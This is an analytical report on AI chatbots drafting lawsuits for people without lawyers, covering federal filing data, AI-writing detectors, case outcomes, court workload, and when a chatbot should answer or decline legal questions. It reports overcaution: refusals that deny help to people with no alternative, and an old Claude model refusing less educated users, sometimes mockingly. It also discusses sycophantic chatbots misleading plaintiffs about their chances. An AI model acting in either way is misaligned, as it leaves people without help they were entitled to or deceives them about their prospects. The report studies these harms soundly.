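The federal court in Vermont used to receive about 45 cases a year from people without lawyers. In fiscal 2024 it received 1,121. Shah and Levy traced nearly all the increase to immigrants asking the court to order the immigration agency to decide their applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more.

Online groups had been sharing instructions for these cases. One Reddit guide described asking Microsoft Copilot to draft the petition and then paying a lawyer on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, $150 to review it. "I knew just AI wasn't enough," the writer explained. An applicant with no legal training couldn't do that review themselves.

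Shah and Levy don't report how these cases ended. Vermont is too small to explain the national trend, since leaving it out lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point in any year.

### Other explanations for the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other reasons people go to court alone. Jason Tashea, who directs technology and data work at the National Center for State Courts, made very similar points in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, so the two are best treated as a single critique.

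Economic distress is one alternative explanation. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Filings by people without lawyers also rose around the Great Recession, long before chatbots. Georgetown Law puts that increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while Law360 Pulse puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. According to the response, the latest rise also began before ChatGPT, in 2021.

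Debt explains a rise in defendants better than a rise in plaintiffs, because people who fall behind on payments get sued, but the number of federal defendants without lawyers fell. The point about timing is only partly right. The share did rise from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022 in one of Shah and Levy's two data series, which runs about three percentage points higher than the figures in the table. But that rise only returned the share to its 2019 level, and by 2025 it had reached 19.9%.

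Another possible explanation is that federal agencies stopped bringing cases on people's behalf. According to Georgetown Law, by October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. This could explain part of the jump in 2025, especially in civil rights cases. But the share had already reached 14.5% in the year to September 2024, before the administration changed.

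These replies make AI a more likely cause but don't prove that it is one. Shah and Levy say only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part. Tashea told Law360 Pulse that the important question is whether AI leads to cases that would otherwise never have reached court, and that "no one has been able to answer that question". The Vermont cases come closest to answering it, but long delays and a popular guide might have produced many of them without Copilot.

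### Finding AI in the complaints

Shah and Levy also ran 200 random complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial AI detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing and that such tools often wrongly flag people who aren't native English speakers. The detector's results on the 800 older complaints partly address this, because those were legal documents and it wrongly flagged only one. The full sample of 1,600 mixes complaints from people with and without lawyers, and probably contains too few from people without them, so 18% isn't the rate for either group. Georgetown Law's response mistakenly describes all 1,600 as coming from people without lawyers.

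Cohen-Sasson devised a measure of likely AI writing and applied it to 12,842 complaints that unrepresented plaintiffs filed between fiscal 2018 and 2025. The measure combines three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those that averaged above the 75th percentile. Some complaints written before ChatGPT were also flagged, so the increase in the flagged share since then is more useful than the share itself. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for pasted text.

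Estimates like these depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings in which judges had found fabricated citations, which AI had almost certainly helped write, and then applied it to complaints from four state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that the resulting San Francisco area figures exclude debt collection. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) gives separate Santa Clara County figures for people with and without lawyers.

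| Complaints | Share with signs of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, with and without lawyers, early 2026 | 18% | Shah and Levy |
| Federal, freely written by people without lawyers, since ChatGPT | 13.9 points above the earlier level | Cohen-Sasson |
| Santa Clara County, people without lawyers, 2024 | 19% | Focal News |
| Santa Clara County, people without lawyers, 2026 | 72% | Focal News |
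| Santa Clara County, lawyers, 2026 | about a third | Focal News |

The courts, years and methods differ, but the Santa Clara figures suggest that the federal studies may have missed a good deal of AI use.

### How the cases ended

The mix of outcomes for unrepresented plaintiffs has changed only a little since chatbots became common. It should have changed more if chatbots had made these plaintiffs much more effective or filled the courts with hopeless claims. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing, so that recent cases had as long to finish as older ones.

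| How the case ended for the person without a lawyer | Before chatbots | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Loss | 19% | 13% |
| Win | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law is partly right that the fall in losses and the rise in settlements may be good news, but most dismissals are also defeats for the person who sued. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, a much smaller drop than in losses alone. Cases that last longer than 180 days, including most that reach a trial, may have changed in other ways.

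More people can get something from a court even if the percentage who do so stays the same. The number of these early-ending cases roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000, and settlements rose from about 390 to over 900. If the settlement rate had stayed at 20%, there would still have been about 800 settlements. So roughly four-fifths of the increase came from the larger number of cases, and the rest from the higher rate.

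Dismissals rose too, from about 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500. There were about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. The records don't show what a typical settlement was worth, so we can't tell from them whether the new plaintiffs gained as a group. Someone whose case fails may have lost a filing fee and many evenings, though Cohen-Sasson notes that some people value being heard even when they lose.

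The same counts allow a rough estimate of how strong the new cases were. If the original 2,000 cases a quarter kept ending in the same proportions as before, judges must have dismissed about 65% of the additional ones, and about 25% must have settled. By that estimate, the typical new case was not much weaker than the typical old one. But chatbots could have helped people who would have sued anyway while also bringing in weaker cases, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the counts.

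### Whether AI-drafted complaints do worse

Cohen-Sasson compared the freely written complaints that looked AI-drafted with the rest. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%).

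There was no clear difference in win rates between flagged and unflagged cases. Cohen-Sasson counted wins only among cases with a clear judgment for one side. There were three wins in the 47 flagged cases (6.4%) and 28 in the 333 unflagged cases (8.4%), so one more win in the flagged group would have erased the difference. As a share of all the cases that had ended, the rates were about 0.7% for flagged cases and 1.5% for unflagged ones, close to Shah and Levy's figure of under 1%.

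Part of the dismissal gap may only reflect when the cases were filed. AI-style complaints became more common each year, so the flagged cases are newer on average. New cases that have already ended are mostly ones that ended quickly, often through an early dismissal.

For example, suppose judges dismiss half of all cases within six months and the other half settle after 18 months, whether or not AI drafted them. Of 100 flagged cases, 60 are two years old and 40 are one year old. All 60 older cases have ended, 30 of them in dismissal. Only 20 of the newer cases have ended, all in dismissal. That makes 50 dismissals among 80 finished cases, or 62.5%. If 80 of 100 unflagged cases are two years old and only 20 are one year old, there are 50 dismissals among 90 finished cases, or 55.6%. The gap in this invented example is about seven points, almost as large as the real one, even though AI makes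 no difference to the outcome.

Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending and that the gap may change as they finish. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter and followed for the same length of time, as Shah and Levy did, would largely remove this problem.

The comparison may also not separate people who used AI from people who didn't. The measure detects text that still reads like a chatbot's, so it could easily miss a complaint whose plaintiff carefully rewrote a chatbot's draft. If AI use among federal plaintiffs is anywhere near the level in Santa Clara, many unflagged complaints also had AI help. The gap could then be between careful and careless users.

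### Three reasons why the gap might be real

Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the gap, if it holds up in better data. One is that chatbots produce polished complaints with too little substance. Federal judges look for plausible facts, and a chatbot can add citations but not facts the plaintiff never mentioned.

Another explanation is that easier drafting brings in weaker cases. The work of writing a complaint used to put people off, which Cohen-Sasson calls a "friction filter" in Law360 Pulse. Apparent first-time filers submitted 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others, which fits this explanation. But Cohen-Sasson could only check whether a plaintiff's name had appeared earlier in the sample, and newcomers might do worse just because they lack experience.

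Drafting can matter little when the claim itself is weak. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) describes Sadnan Khan, who relied heavily on AI to claim unfair dismissal from the supermarket chain ALDI. Khan hadn't worked there for the six months that such a claim requires. Khan continued after a warning about the claim's prospects and had to pay A$1,230 towards ALDI's expenses.

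The last explanation is sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with a plaintiff's account may make a weak claim look strong. Easier drafting could also bring weaker cases to court, but sycophancy would do so by misleading plaintiffs about their chances. A plaintiff who knows a claim has a 5% chance may reasonably decide it is worth $405 and a weekend's work, but if a chatbot has led the plaintiff to believe the chance is 60%, the decision to sue rests on an error.

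Court records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Cohen-Sasson suggests studying judges' reasons for dismissal, having experts rate the underlying claims, and running experiments with lay users. The table shows what each kind of study might find.

| Explanation | A study that would test it | A result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Polished but empty drafting | Lawyers interview plaintiffs whose complaints failed for lack of facts | The plaintiffs had the necessary facts but left them out |
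| Weaker cases | Lawyers rate the claims without knowing who used AI | Claims behind AI-drafted complaints get lower ratings |
| Sycophancy | People with weak claims use either an agreeable chatbot or a frank one, at random | More of those with the agreeable chatbot decide to sue |

### The same people doing worse, or new people suing

A higher dismissal rate could mean that AI harmed people who would have sued anyway, or that it led people with weaker claims to sue when they otherwise wouldn't have. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who would sue with or without a chatbot, judges would dismiss 54 of their cases if they wrote the complaints themselves.

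Suppose that, without a chatbot, 100 people sue and judges dismiss 54 of their cases. If a chatbot makes their complaints worse and judges dismiss 61, seven people lose a chance they would otherwise have had. If the chatbot instead improves their complaints, judges might dismiss only 50. But if it also leads 60 more people to sue, and judges dismiss 48 of those cases, the overall dismissal rate is again about 61% (98 of 160). This is the same rate even though the chatbot has helped four of the original plaintiffs survive dismissal, along with 12 people who would otherwise never have sued.

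James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer whose firm was defending a case, told Law360 Pulse that the plaintiff had filed five or six "very lengthy" amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer, but that doesn't show she would have done better alone without AI.

Nan Zhong looks more like someone who went to court because of AI. He approached about 80 lawyers and organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, but couldn't find one to take the cases. He and his son then used AI to draft the complaints, and later partly defeated a motion to dismiss. But Zhong manages software engineers at Google and is probably better than most people at checking a chatbot's work.

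Amr Abouelmagd, a parent in a cross-border custody dispute, had more complete success. He and his ex-wife took their case to the US Supreme Court, both without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). ChatGPT helped him write his motions, and friends and court clerks advised him. There was no opposing lawyer to exploit any mistakes in his papers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor ruled in his favour in December 2025.

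To tell which version of events is more common, researchers would need to know what people would have done without a chatbot. It would be more practical to give a random half of people with a grievance an improved chatbot and the rest an ordinary one than to offer a chatbot to only some of them, because the others could use one anyway. Researchers would then have to follow everyone, including those who decided not to sue.

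### The work this makes for courts

Courts have more work because there are more cases involving someone without a lawyer, and each case now produces more docket entries, which record every motion, order, response or hearing. Shah and Levy counted these entries in the 54 of 94 federal district courts for which they had full data. Cases of this kind filed in spring 2025 averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before chatbots. Total entries per court rose 158%, reflecting about 87% more cases and an average of 38% more entries per case.

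Lawyers' cases also grew, from an average of 18.2 entries to 22.5. Lawyers have taken up AI too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said in a 2026 survey that they used it at work. Lawyers still handle five-sixths of the cases, so a small rise in each produces a large total increase. If the spring 2025 averages held for a full year in every court, lawyers' cases would produce about 880,000 more early entries a year than before, and cases without lawyers about 570,000 more. This rough count supports Georgetown Law's complaint that talk of a burden puts too much blame on people who can't afford lawyers.

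An entry in an unrepresented person's case may take a judge longer, however, because the judge often has to work out what the person wants. Judges have begun to object to the volume of filings. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote that a litigant can't "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

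Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, predicted that cheap legal drafting would let more people bring claims but might make the courts worse at dealing with them. So far, only the first effect is visible in the federal data. Shah and Levy found that cases still took about as long as before the pandemic. Any delays would also affect people who never used a chatbot. The courts couldn't easily add judges in response, because only Congress can create federal judgeships.

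Australia's Federal Court had a similar increase. In the year to mid-2026, it assigned judges 861 cases brought by people representing themselves, up from 477 the year before. The court said such cases can need two to three times as many hearings, orders and messages as cases in which everyone has a lawyer. EconoTimes notes that the court's figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study for England and Wales.

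### What federal records leave out

The federal studies are almost entirely about plaintiffs, so they provide little evidence about people sued in state courts. In Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants facing eviction never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). If a chatbot got more of these tenants to respond on time, the gain could be larger than any in the federal figures, but those figures wouldn't include it. The Stanford study of AI writing in state courts wouldn't measure it either, because it examined complaints, which plaintiffs file.

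Records of lawsuits also miss disputes that end before anyone sues. A tenant might recover a deposit with a letter that a chatbot wrote. A worker might give up a good claim because a chatbot wrongly said it was too late, and another might drop a hopeless claim after frank advice from one. Most of the people who shared their chats with JUSTICE wanted this kind of help, so court statistics may miss most of the good and harm that chatbots do.

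Stanford researchers are running a randomized trial in the Los Angeles eviction court of redesigned notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. They also plan to evaluate an AI tool that checks default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them, another that directs tenants to legal help, and an online system for settling disputes. Stanford has announced no results yet, and none of these studies tests the ordinary chatbots that tenants already use.

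## Product defaults for users who cannot check an answer

A tenant with a summons is unlikely to change a chatbot's settings, so the company that makes the chatbot decides, through its defaults, whether it answers, asks a question first or declines. A default that suits a lawyer may be too risky for someone who can't check the answer, but a more cautious one may deprive another person of the only help they have.

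### When a model should answer

The earlier formula for the average value of a chatbot's answers also works for a single question. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an answer is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* to the user on average. As before, *b* is the gain from acting on a right answer, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *d* is the chance that the user catches an error. Declining is worth zero, because it leaves the user with their next-best option. The model should therefore answer when

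$$p > \frac{(1 - d)L}{b + (1 - d)L}$$

The table applies this to the invented lawyer and tenant, and to three variations on the tenant.

| User | *d* | *b* | *L* | Answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Tenant | 0.1 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Tenant who could check as well as the lawyer | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Tenant with other good help | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
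| Tenant who would otherwise ignore the court papers | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |

A company needs to know more than whether a user can check an answer to decide how cautious to be. Being unable to check raises the tenant's threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a strong argument for caution. But the tenant who would otherwise ignore the papers is just as bad at checking, and would gain on average even from a model that was wrong four times out of five.

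Declining can also be worth more or less than zero. If the chatbot refers the ordinary tenant to a service whose help is worth 1, the threshold for answering rises from 0.75 to 0.83. If a refusal wastes the tenant's evening and leaves them worse off by 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.71.

### Whether a model knows its own chances

To use a threshold, a model needs a good estimate of *p*. In *Commit or Abstain?*, M. Mikail Demir, an information scientist at the University at Albany, tested whether models notice when the right legal authority is missing. Demir used 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five statements described what that case decided, or answer that none did. For 1,670 of the excerpts, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

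Six ordinary language models still picked a statement in many of those 1,670 excerpts, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and all ran at their lowest reasoning setting except GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning mode. The results may therefore not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

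Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a statement in only 30% of the excerpts that had no correct one. But it also abstained on 26% of the excerpts that did have one, compared with under 8% for every ordinary model. The published rates imply that, despite its caution, Jev chose a wrong statement about as often as Gemini, in 18% to 19% of all excerpts, because it made more mistakes when a correct statement was available.

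Demir cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% by accepting Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed. This added about 1% to the cost and raised needless abstentions from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on *k*, the number of needless abstentions that do as much harm as one wrong citation. Demir knew of no estimate of *k* for legal research and tried values of 1, 5 and 10. In the terms used here, *k* is (1 − *d*)*L*/*b*, the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The table uses *k* to combine both kinds of error into one score, where lower is better.

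| User | *k* | Harm per 100 questions, Gemini alone | Harm per 100 questions, with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.4 | 10 | 16 |
| Tenant | 3 | 58 | 41 |
| Tenant with other good help | 9 | 169 | 97 |

The second model helps the tenant and hinders the lawyer, but the lawyer's result could easily change. If the lawyer can look up a withheld answer in a minute, a needless abstention does little harm, and the second model is worth having once *k* exceeds about 1.1.

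Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a legal tool, not its vendor, should choose how cautious the tool is. That makes sense for a firm that can test the tool on its own cases. A tenant has no basis for choosing, so the vendor's default determines how cautious the tool is. Demir's system also passes doubtful items to a person who can look them up, but a tenant at home may have no one to do that.

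A simpler approach would be to ask the model how sure it is, but weak models can be badly overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on a hard test with ten options per question, such models were right 16% to 29% of the time, while their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence can be useful, but that rewording the request could change the score for the same answer enough to move it across a threshold. It recommends checking elsewhere when confidence is low and not treating high confidence as proof.

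Missing facts make *p* even harder to estimate. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models filled gaps in incomplete requests with their own assumptions 41.1% of the time. Performance on incomplete requests was twice as likely to get worse when the model or its instructions changed. A company that adjusts a default and tests it only on complete questions could therefore miss harm to people who leave facts out. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that even leading models don't reliably abstain when facts are missing.

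Permission to abstain can also produce vaguer answers that are harder to check. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested four models on Taiwanese law. When the models were allowed not to cite a statute, three of them named an exact article only about 5% of the time. Of those three models' answers without an exact citation, 85.7% still appealed to the law in general terms, such as "under the relevant provisions".

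### Deciding who gets the cautious setting

A company could use one setting for everyone, ask users to state their role, infer their expertise from how they write, or set the level of caution based on the task's stakes.

| Basis for the setting | Who gets the wrong setting | Privacy | False claims | Condescension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting for all | Anyone unlike the user it was designed for | Needs no personal data | No reason to make them | Experts may feel patronised |
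| Role the user states | Lawyers outside their field, laypeople with expert help | Reveals one fact | Easy to make | Slight, if the question is neutral |
| Expertise inferred from writing | Laypeople who paste in legal text, lawyers in a hurry | Creates a profile the user may not know about | Possible by copying jargon | Serious when the guess is wrong |
| Stakes of the task | People who don't mention what is at stake | Uses only the conversation | A user can call a real case hypothetical | Slight, since everyone gets the same treatment |

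Researchers have started to build systems that infer expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) looked at the length, jargon and readability of people's messages, and found that experts wrote longer ones with more jargon. *ExPerT* (2026) also uses typing behaviour. It instructs an AI model to sort users into five levels, from novice to expert, and to strictly avoid overestimating them. But a tenant who pastes in a letter from the landlord's lawyer would supply plenty of jargon without understanding it. Underestimating users is also risky. For example, an old Claude model refused less educated users more often, sometimes mockingly.

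A classifier would have to be very accurate to be worth using. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its answer is worth 0.44 to the lawyer and −1.8 to the tenant, so ideally it would answer only the lawyer. If half the users are lawyers and the classifier misidentifies more than about 20% of each group, the product does better by declining to answer anyone. If only one user in 20 is a lawyer, which may be more realistic for a general chatbot, the limit is about 1.3%.

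Asking users for their role avoids secret profiling, but a tenant who discovers that "I'm a lawyer" brings fuller answers has good reason to type it. A user's role also doesn't show what other help they have, and two tenants with no legal training can have thresholds of 0.90 and 0.13 depending on that help. Asking "Is anyone else helping you with this?" would distinguish them, and few people would find the question insulting or have a reason to answer falsely.

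A default based on stakes has an advantage over the other three because a missed court deadline is dangerous for everyone. It would let a chatbot give the courthouse's address freely and take more care over a document the user is about to file. But the chatbot has to find out what is at stake. The tenant who wrote that a man "gave me another one on friday" never mentioned a summons, so a system that looked for that word would treat the message as a request for help with a letter. The best option is probably a default based on stakes, with the chatbot asking a question or two about what papers the user has received and who else is helping.

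### What each measure asks of the user

A company can use warnings, questions, links and other measures instead of having its product simply answer or refuse. Most of these measures work only if the user acts on them, and some users can't.

| Measure | What the user has to do | Does it help someone who can't judge the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the answer | Supply facts | Yes, if they are the right questions |
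| Step-by-step form | Supply facts | Yes, for problems its designers foresaw |
| Links to official sources | Open and understand them | For simple facts such as a deadline, but rarely for a defence |
| Stated uncertainty | Check the doubtful parts | Only if they have somewhere to check |
| Prompt to check | Know how to check | Rarely |
| General warning | Decide which answers to doubt | Hardly |
| Refusal | Find help elsewhere | Only if it exists |
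| Referral | Contact another service | Yes, if the service can take them |

When an AI asks questions before answering, it can draw out facts a layperson leaves out, but the questions also make people less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions from the AI assistant about their preferences. Each person then received one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that couldn't be installed in time.

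The people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more recommendations unchanged, both faulty (52% vs. 39%) and good (76% vs. 61%). They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't rate the assistant as significantly more trustworthy. They were also more likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than one on a topic it hadn't (43%). Users might likewise be more likely to accept a miscalculated deadline from a legal chatbot that had asked them when the summons arrived.

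Even so, the questions are probably worth asking. Suppose the invented tenant accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Zheng and colleagues measured. If the model was right 60% of the time without questions, asking them would have to raise its accuracy to about 63% to make up for the tenant accepting more wrong answers. If the model was already right more than about 74% of the time, the tenant would benefit even without an improvement in accuracy, because they would act on more of the right answers. Participants in the experiment could find every mistake by rereading a short list of requirements. A tenant who can't recognise a legal mistake has less vigilance to lose, so questions should suit them better than they suit someone who can check the answer.

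On a form such as California's tick-box answer, a tenant can check entries about facts, like whether the heater works, without any legal knowledge. A chatbot could do the same by listing, in plain words, the facts it has relied on and asking the tenant whether each is true. The tenant could then catch a wrong date, though not a wrong legal rule.

### Measures that leave the checking to the user

Links to sources have produced some of the better results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions and showed them an AI answer to each, half of which were right. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

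| What came with the AI's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Chatbots almost always explain their answers, so the last two rows are closest to ordinary use. In those rows, links cut agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points.

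Of the 308 people who had links, 189 never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, only one of 21 people caught an answer that contradicted its own source. Kim and colleagues' questions were also easier to settle from a web page than most legal questions. Almost any tenant who opened a link to a court's page on deadlines could benefit from it, but a 30-page appeal decision mainly helps lawyers.

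People did not need expertise to notice contradictions. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Making a model more consistent but not more accurate therefore removes one of the few warning signs that a layperson can use.

Experiments with showing users an AI's uncertainty have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes two laboratory studies in which cues about uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers or helped people catch errors. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the effect depends on what the cues mark. Marking the model's uncertainty about individual words made people agree with it more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking its uncertainty about relationships between things in the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they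 relied on the markings instead. A tenant could similarly assume that an unmarked sentence is safe to rely on.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty to users may not help much. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that these explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People were, however, slightly more confident when the AI was more certain.

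A more basic weakness of a standard warning is that it appears on right and wrong answers alike. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing repeated disclaimers, or may take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person trial that compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only hinted at the conclusion. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Some people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

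Prompting people to question the chatbot rarely changed their answers in a small study that Kim and colleagues ran before their main experiment. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three. A prompt to make one specific check, such as "Read me the date at the top of the summons", might work better because a tenant would know exactly what to do.

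### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells them to give people information on legal, medical and financial matters, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. They should also add a short disclaimer, suggest professional help where appropriate, or both. In the document's examples, a model breaks the rule if it merely declines to answer a user who asks whether to buy a company's shares, or if it tells a dizzy user, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

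Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published standards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, averaged 79% but scored lower on the rule about regulated advice.

In October 2025 OpenAI barred customers from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Rumours spread that ChatGPT had stopped discussing legal and medical problems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied any change, and that earlier policies had contained a similar line.

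The wording has since narrowed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. On its face, that covers a company selling a chatbot lawyer but not a tenant asking ChatGPT about their own eviction. OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes legal or housing actions, including submissions, without human review. It doesn't say that the reviewer must be qualified, so a tenant who glances at a document before an AI agent files it might satisfy the rule.

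Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats as high-risk any use of Claude to advise individuals on their legal rights or a specific legal matter, or to prepare legal documents for them to sign or file. A qualified person must review the advice before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must know that AI helped produce it. These requirements don't apply to general information, such as explaining a law without applying it to someone's circumstances. Anthropic places the duty on whoever uses Claude to make the recommendation. This suits a company advising tenants better than a tenant using Claude, who is unlikely to have a qualified reviewer.

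Both companies set a default by task, separating information from advice. But this distinction doesn't depend on how likely the answer is to be correct. "California tenants have ten days to answer an eviction summons, not counting weekends and court holidays" is information. "Your answer is due on 6 March" is closer to advice, yet a model given the date of service can work out the deadline with near certainty, and the tenant needs that date more than the general rule. A general account of how judges view broken heaters counts as information even if the model is quite likely to get it wrong.

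### What a refusal costs

Refusing to give tailored advice protects people only if they have something better to turn to. Suppose again that a model has a 60% chance of being right. A refusal spares the tenant with other good help an expected loss of 3.0, but deprives the tenant who would have ignored the court papers of an expected gain of 3.24. A company that looked only at complaints about bad advice would learn about losses like the first tenant's but not about the gain the second tenant missed.

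Almost all the chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey had other help, which somewhat supports caution. But a referral can help very little. In the Philadelphia divorce trial, few of the people who got only a referral and an offer of answers by telephone ended their marriages in the proper court. A chatbot that names a clinic would help more if it also gave the opening hours and wrote a summary of the case for the tenant to take along.

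Restrictive defaults also disadvantage laypeople more than lawyers. A lawyer can ask which defences California allows when a landlord fails to repair the heating, then apply the general information to the client's case. Under Anthropic's rules, the lawyer may also be the qualified person who reviews a tailored answer. The tenant needs someone to apply the rule to the facts, which a cautious chatbot does not do. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people often failed to use correct information that the chatbot had given them, so giving laypeople only the general rule may help them little.

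A refusal may not keep a tenant facing eviction away from AI. They could switch to a less cautious, perhaps weaker chatbot, or say the eviction is a friend's. In disguising their situation, they may leave out facts that a good answer needs.

A chatbot can avoid much of this loss by applying the threshold to each part of an answer. Suppose its confidence is 95% for the tenant's deadline, 80% that the broken heater is a defence, and 50% that the judge would accept a particular repayment plan. With a threshold of 75%, it should state the deadline, help the tenant raise the heater in the official form, and suggest asking the lawyer on duty at the courthouse about the repayment plan. If the tenant says the courthouse has no such lawyer and nobody else can help, the threshold falls, and the chatbot may do better to answer the question about the plan as well.

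## Checking by someone other than the user

A tenant who can't check a chatbot's answer may still be safe if somebody else has checked it, such as a lawyer working for the chatbot's maker, an adviser at a charity or a clerk at the court. This can also save a lot of work, because many people ask the same questions.

### Checking a rule once

Suppose 1,000 California tenants each ask a chatbot how long they have to answer an eviction complaint. If each spends half an hour checking the answer, they spend 500 hours in total, and many will give up or look in the wrong place. A housing lawyer could confirm the rule and keep it up to date in perhaps two hours, which would cost 40 cents per tenant at $200 an hour.

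The lawyer is also more likely to catch a mistake. If the chatbot has a 20% chance of getting the rule wrong and each tenant has a 10% chance of noticing, an average of 180 tenants will act on a wrong deadline. If the lawyer catches 90% of errors, the average falls to 20, even if the tenants stop checking. But that average reflects a 2% chance that the chatbot gets the rule wrong, the lawyer misses the error, and all 1,000 tenants get the wrong deadline.

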